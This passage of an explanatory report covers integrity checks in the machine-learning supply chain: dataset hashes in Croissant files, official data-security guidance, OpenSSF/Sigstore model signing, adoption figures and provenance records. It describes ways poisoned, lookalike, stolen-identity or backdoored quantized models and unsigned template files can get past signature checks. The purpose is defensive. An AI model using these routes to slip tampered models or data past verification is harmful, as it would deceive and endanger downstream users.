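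PASS is also an example in MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026). Croissant is a standard way to describe a dataset so that software can find and load it. A Croissant file gives the dataset's licence, lists its data files and explains what their columns contain. It can also give a SHA-256 hash for each file.

The hash is optional. MLCommons, the consortium behind the format, strongly recommends it for datasets with version numbers but advises against it for files that the owner still updates. In one sample dataset, share prices are stored in one file per year, and the current year's file gets no hash until the year is over. Several sample hashes in the specification are only 32 characters long, half the length of a real SHA-256 hash, so they are poor examples to copy. For a dataset like CommonPool, a hash in the Croissant file would cover the list of addresses but not the pictures,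 which need their own hashes inside the list.

The Croissant format could bring file hashes to many datasets. *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of thousands of datasets now use it. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, requires it for papers submitted to its dataset tracks. Most authors rely on hubs to generate their Croissant files automatically, and the results often can't be used to check a dataset's individual files.

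Al Attrach's team uploaded seven datasets to Hugging Face and Kaggle to see what Croissant descriptions the sites would generate. Hugging Face's descriptions had a placeholder link where the hash should have been. Kaggle's gave one MD5 hash for the whole archive. The missing hash matters less on Hugging Face, where a user can pin a commit, which already identifies the exact version of every file in the repository. But someone who has only the Croissant file and a copy of the data from elsewhere can't tell whether they match.

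The team's own tool, Croissant Baker, computes a SHA-256 hash for each file on the owner's machine, so it also works for medical data that the owner is not allowed to upload. The researchers damaged some datasets on purpose, and validation detected a missing file, a renamed file and a renamed column. They did not test a file whose values had changed but whose name and columns had not, as in the caption swap. The recorded hash would reveal that change too, but only if the user's software compares it with the hash of the downloaded file.

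### Official advice from 2025

Hash checks are now part of official security advice in several countries. On 22 May 2025, the US National Security Agency announced guidance written with CISA, the FBI and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (NSA, 2025). The guidance is voluntary and is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as government agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

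NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) advises people who train on other people's data to check hashes when they download it and discard anything that fails. Before storing a dataset, they should look for malicious or inaccurate material and then sign the version they accept. They should strongly consider requiring the supplier to certify that the data contains nothing known to be compromised. The guidance also recommends checking the stored data's certificate before each training run and stopping the run if the check fails.

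The agencies advise dataset maintainers to publish the hashes, download the items on their lists again from time to time, and either remove any that have changed or flag them for review. The advice is sound, but the agencies don't estimate how much data would be lost. Maintainers of Conceptual Captions 3M would have to remove or review 1.8 million changed pictures. At ten seconds each, one person would need 5,000 hours to review them all. Maintainers of large free datasets are unlikely to have that much time, so they would have to remove most of the changed pictures or rely on software to review them.

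The agencies acknowledge that hashes help little with raw web crawls, because no maintainer has reviewed an original version to compare later copies against. For these crawls, they repeat the Carlini team's suggestion to trust only image-caption pairs that appear on many sites. They tell organisations that can't properly examine web-crawled data not to use it until better safeguards exist.

### Whether the first copy was clean

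A matching hash can't show that the maintainer's copy was harmless. If someone posted a comfrey photograph with the caption "foxglove in flower" before the crawler arrived, the maintainer would hash it along with everything else. Every later download would then pass the check and include the mislabelled photograph. For this defence, Carlini's team assumed that the list was clean and the maintainer honest.

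The best time to compute a hash is therefore when the maintainer first collects the picture. Some of the domains in COYO-700M had expired before the dataset's release, so new owners could already have replaced pictures by then. Hashes computed at collection would have exposed any such replacements, whereas hashes computed at release could have been taken from the replacements themselves.

The plant company has an easier job than these maintainers because it needs only a few thousand photographs. Its staff can check that each one shows the right plant, save the approved files, and keep the hashes on a separate system. *Trainwreck* recommends keeping a similar clean reference copy of any training set. If the company kept only one copy and no separate hashes, and an intruder altered the photographs on its server, it would have nothing to compare them with.

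## Signing models and datasets

A published hash does not protect against someone who can replace it, such as a stranger who has taken over the northmoor account. A signature ties the hash to an identity, so the plant company's engineer can check who signed the files and whether they have changed.

To sign its model, northmoor runs a program that hashes the model and signs the hash with a private key, which northmoor keeps secret. The engineer checks the signature with the matching public key, which anyone may have. The check fails if anyone has changed the files since northmoor signed them, or if the signature came from a different private key.

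Signing is also useful for models that change. Pinning a commit allows only one revision, but northmoor's public key can verify every version northmoor signs. The engineer can confirm that a correction came from northmoor before testing it and moving the pin.

### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a free tool for signing models on 4 April 2025. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) explain in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that it works with models of any format and size. The project's leaders came from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) is still labelled "Alpha" in the package index.

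The signing tool hashes every file in the model's folder and lists the hashes in a manifest. It then produces one signature for the manifest and saves the result as a separate file, leaving the model's own files unchanged. A manifest can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets together, according to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). When an engineer verifies the download, the tool hashes the files again, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature. A changed configuration file would make the check fail even if the weights were intact.

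A publisher can sign with its own long-lived key or with a certificate from its company's system. A publisher with a long-lived key has to guard it for years, replace it if it is stolen and tell every user about the replacement. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, lets people sign with an account they already have.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the process. A northmoor developer logs in through an identity provider, such as Google or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links the developer's identity to a temporary key. The certificate may last only ten minutes, which is long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public, append-only log. The log entry shows that the developer signed while the certificate was valid, so the engineer can still verify the model years later.

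To verify a model signed this way, the engineer gives the tool the signer's expected identity and the provider that should have confirmed it. The tool rejects a signature from anyone else. The engineer should run this check before loading the model, because loading a pickle file can run code. Maruseac's team also recommends checks when a publisher uploads a model to a hub and when someone uses it as the starting point for another model.

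### Who signs models

Hugging Face supports the older method of signing Git commits. This helps because anyone can type a false author name into a commit. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that users can sign commits with a personal key and upload the public half to their account. The website marks a commit "Verified" if the signature matches.

Very few people signed their commits to Hugging Face model repositories in 2023. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu et al., 2024) examined 2.02 million commits from that year, in about 100,000 model repositories with at least five commits each. Only about 1,240 were signed, or one in 1,600, and Hugging Face could verify just 296 of those. The researchers couldn't find out why the rest failed because Hugging Face doesn't publish its users' keys. Some signers may never have uploaded theirs.

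The missing keys also limit what a downloader can check. In the forum thread *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a user reports that Git's own verification command and the website give different results because some keys can't be found. Anyone without the key has to rely on the website's "Verified" mark, which would be no help if an intruder controlled the website.

Signing requirements seem to affect how often people sign more than warnings do. On Maven Central, a Java code registry that requires signatures, 97.1% of files published in 2023 had one. Schorlemmer's team found no increase in signing after well-known attacks or new government guidance. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.9 billion commits, but it covers open-source code in general, so it can't show whether model signing has become more common.

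Some large companies have begun to sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that every model the company publishes in NGC, its catalogue, has been signed since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* also describes all of them as signed. However, NVIDIA's account of its security process describes signing every model as an eventual goal. Customers should therefore look for the "Signed" badge on the particular version they want.

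NVIDIA's examples of signed models include Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA signs models just before it publishes them, so the signature shows that this copy came from NVIDIA, but not that it matches the weights Meta trained.

IBM released its Granite 4.0 models on 2 October 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*). IBM announced that it had signed all the 4.0 checkpoints on Hugging Face. The signature is an ordinary file in each repository, so IBM didn't need special support from Hugging Face. IBM's *Granite* advertises signing for the later Granite 4.2 too, although IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* still calls signing experimental.

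Google's work with Kaggle is less advanced. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Kaggle among the hubs that have adopted the format, but describes what Google built there as a prototype and an experiment, so it doesn't show that Kaggle signs ordinary uploads today. Under the design, Kaggle would sign each model automatically during upload, verify the signature and display the result.

In September 2026, Hugging Face's documentation still described only GPG commit signing. In *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, ralphbean, a contributor to the OpenSSF project, noted that Hugging Face did not sign the files it received and that the project hoped to change this. In June 2026, Hugging Face began to let automated build systems publish models without a stored access token. This removes a token that could leak, but it doesn't give downloaders a signature to check.

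### The case for signing by default

In *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Google and elsewhere argue that hubs should sign every upload by default. They start from attacks such as PoisonGPT and risks such as the access tokens that Lanyado found. They doubt that technical measures can prevent most such attacks, since many rely on tricking people or finding leaked access tokens, so they aim to make tampering visible.

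Sigstore's log is based on Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs that record the certificates browsers use to identify websites. Engineers created Certificate Transparency after the 2011 hack of DigiNotar, a company that issued such certificates. A website's owner can search the logs for certificates they never requested. Similarly, northmoor could search Sigstore's log for signatures in its name that nobody there had made.

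Meiklejohn's team considers three objections: that open models have more urgent problems, that the tools are changing too fast, and that signing would take too long. The team's measurements convincingly answer the objection about time. Hashing and signing the largest Llama 3.1 model, about 2.3 terabytes of files, took 32 minutes on a powerful machine. Nearly all of that was hashing, and the signature took 0.6 seconds. The 8-billion-parameter version took 1.5 seconds in total. The team answers the objection about changing tools by putting signing into hubs, so that developers would not have to change their training software.

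Their reply on urgency is weaker. They point out that attackers are already exploiting open models, but several of their examples involve malware or lookalike names, which a signature alone does not stop.

Earlier attempts at signing also give reason for doubt. PyPI, the main registry for Python code, dropped support for one kind of signature in May 2023 because few people used it and many of the signatures couldn't be verified. Sigstore addresses the verification problem by removing long-lived keys. But Schorlemmer's results for Docker Hub, a registry of container images, suggest that good tools aren't enough to get people to sign. All the signatures made with Docker's built-in tool were valid, but people signed just 1% of image versions in 2023. This supports the proposal to make signing the default.

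A public log also helps only if somebody reads it. IBM can monitor every signature made in its name, but the hobbyist who published the plant company's adapter probably won't. Somebody who can sign as northmoor could sign two versions of a model and show them to different users. Both would pass verification until someone noticed the extra entry in the log, so Google's (2025) claim that the log rules this out seems too strong.

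### Four attacks on a signed model

Suppose the plant company's script checks for a signature before it loads a base model. It can accept any valid signature, or only one from the identity that northmoor has used before. The table shows what would happen in four cases.

| Case | Script accepts any valid signature | Script accepts only northmoor's known identity |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger re-registers northmoor and signs with a new identity | Loads | Stops |
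| A lookalike account signs its own model | Loads | Stops |
| A thief signs with northmoor's stolen identity | Loads | Loads |
| northmoor signs a model it trained on poisoned data | Loads | Loads |

In the first case, the stranger controls the account but can't log in as the old developers, so the signature on the replacement is valid but names the wrong person. Automatic signing could weaken this protection, because in the Kaggle prototype the hub signs each model with the uploader's identity on the hub. If a hub based that identity on the account name alone and let people reuse old names, it would sign the stranger's model as northmoor, and the model would pass verification. To prevent this, the hub would have to retire old names or identify uploaders by a permanent account number that is never reassigned.

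A model published under a lookalike name can also have a genuine signature. If Huynh and Hardouin had signed their edited model as EleuterAI, the signature would have correctly named EleuterAI, without the "h" in EleutherAI. Google (2023) argued that signatures would make attacks like PoisonGPT detectable, because a tampered model would either fail verification or be traced to the attacker. Tracing the attacker doesn't protect the first victims, and it may be impossible if the attacker used a throwaway account. Google also proposed that hubs put a badge on every signed model, which could make a fake look more trustworthy if visitors took the badge as approval of the publisher.

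In the third case, the protection depends on what the thief has stolen. With only a Hugging Face write token, a thief could replace the weights in one of IBM's repositories but couldn't sign them as IBM, which signs through its own login system, so the signature check would fail. It would also fail if an intruder on Hugging Face's servers, like the one in July 2026, altered the files. Having the hub sign every upload automatically is the most convenient design, but it loses some of this protection because a stolen upload token may be enough to get a valid signature.

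A thief who can log in as northmoor's signer, or who controls the system that signs its releases, can produce signatures that pass the check in any design. Short-lived certificates limit the damage, since a key copied from a developer's laptop is useless after ten minutes. The thief's signatures also appear in the public log, but the engineer's script won't flag them.

In the last case, nobody has stolen or faked anything. If northmoor trained on captions that swapped foxglove and comfrey, its signature correctly shows that the files are the ones it meant to publish. Google assumes in its argument for signing that nobody has compromised the training systems, and Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that users can't learn anything from a signature about how a model behaves.

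### Knowing whose signature to expect

Signing would stop the first two attacks only if the engineer had decided in advance whose signature to accept. The engineer also has to learn that signer's identity from a source the attacker doesn't control. If the only source is the model's page on the hub, an attacker who takes over the account can change the identity listed there.

IBM publishes the identity of its expected signer on its own website, outside Hugging Face. The user gives the verification tool the IBM email address and login service listed there. Someone who altered a Granite repository would also have to change IBM's website to mislead a new user, and a user who had already saved the instructions would still be safe.

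NVIDIA instructs users to download its public certificate from the NGC service, which also supplies the models and signatures. An intruder with enough control of that service might be able to replace all three. A company can reduce this risk by saving the certificate once and using that copy to verify later downloads.

The script also has to stop if the signature is missing. Otherwise an attacker could avoid the check by deleting the signature file. This rule is hard to apply to every model today because most have no signature. The plant company could require signatures from publishers that provide them and rely on pinned commits for the rest.

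A publisher may have a good reason to change its identity, such as a merger. The engineer should confirm the change with the publisher before updating the script, as they would investigate a missing commit before removing a pin.

Even when the signer is known, someone has to verify the signature. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that companies which download signed models mostly still verify them by hand. One exception is a Sigstore tool for Kubernetes, a system for running software on groups of servers. The tool, which Red Hat includes in one of its products, adds a verification step only to programs that the operator has labelled.

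### Files outside the signature

A signature protects only the files in its manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) studied an attack through the templates and metadata files that accompany a model. The attack evaded signing when the publisher had signed only the weights, as publishers often do. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but the study found that this is rare on open hubs. The OpenSSF format can cover a whole folder, so the gap comes from how people use signatures.

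The plant company's adapter has a similar gap. The adapter author's signature could protect the base model's name in the configuration file, but not the base model itself, which needs its own signature or a pinned commit.

Signing tools support datasets less well than models. OpenSSF listed dataset signing as a next step when it launched version 1.0. The format it published in June 2025 allows datasets in the manifest, and *Sentry* (2025) applies Sigstore-style signatures to both datasets and models. If fernhollow signed its captions, a stranger who took over the account couldn't swap plant names without invalidating the signature. The signature would protect the photographs only if the signed list included their hashes and the downloader checked them.

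### Provenance records and training data

A provenance record describes how a file was made. The best-known standard is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which software developers created to record how a program was built. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a SLSA record lists the system that built the program, the instructions and settings it used, and the hashes of the components that went in. The system signs the record so others can detect later changes to it.

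Meiklejohn's team compares training a model to building a program, with the training data as one of the components. A record for caption-base could list northmoor's training program, its settings, and the hash of each dataset. If someone later discovered swapped captions in one version of a dataset, the plant company could check the record to see whether its base model was trained on that version. Without the record, the company would have to ask northmoor and rely on someone there remembering.

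The record doesn't show whether the data was clean. If northmoor trained on the swapped captions, the record would contain the correct hash of the poisoned dataset. If northmoor started from someone else's checkpoint, the plant company would also need a record for that checkpoint.

The company also wouldn't learn how the model reached it. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that SLSA doesn't cover a file's journey from its maker to its user, and that Sigstore's log shows who signed a file but not which registry supplied it. This gap matters less for poisoning, since an unchanged file is equally safe whichever registry it comes from.

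Trusted provenance for machine learning is still largely a plan. In 2025 Sigstore described it as a future step, and Maruseac's team hoped to add details such as training data sources to the signature format. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, likewise presents signing as a step towards tamper-proof records.

Northmoor might also lie about its data, or one of its systems might be compromised and record the wrong dataset. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that trainers publish a short cryptographic commitment to all their training data. A trainer could later prove that a particular item was or wasn't on the committed list without revealing the other items. That could help if researchers published a set of known poisoned documents. Building the commitment took 96 seconds for 100 million items. But the method doesn't prove that the trainer used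 the committed data, and in 2025 the ways to prove that without revealing the data did not scale to large models.

Another way to test a record is to repeat the work and compare the results. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tried this with quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its weights less precisely. Someone other than the original publisher often makes the smaller copy, so the publisher's signature doesn't cover it. That person can sign the copy, but Liu and Tsai note that they could sign a backdoored copy just as easily.

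Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories that use GGUF, a popular format for quantized models. Of the 198 they could assess, none recorded everything their test required for reproducing a file exactly, partly because GGUF has no field for the software environment used to make the file. In a closer trial with four repositories, the published information wasn't enough to reproduce any of the files in Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format. Liu and Tsai then supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, a more detailed recipe. With these additions, seven of the eight quantized files they tested, which included other formats, matched exactly on one common type of processor.

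The trial shows that repeating a calculation can be a way to check it when the records are complete, but quantization is a short calculation compared with training. To repeat northmoor's training run, the plant company would need all the original data, a far more detailed record, and as much computing power as northmoor used. For most models, the company will have to trust the publisher's list of datasets without checking it.
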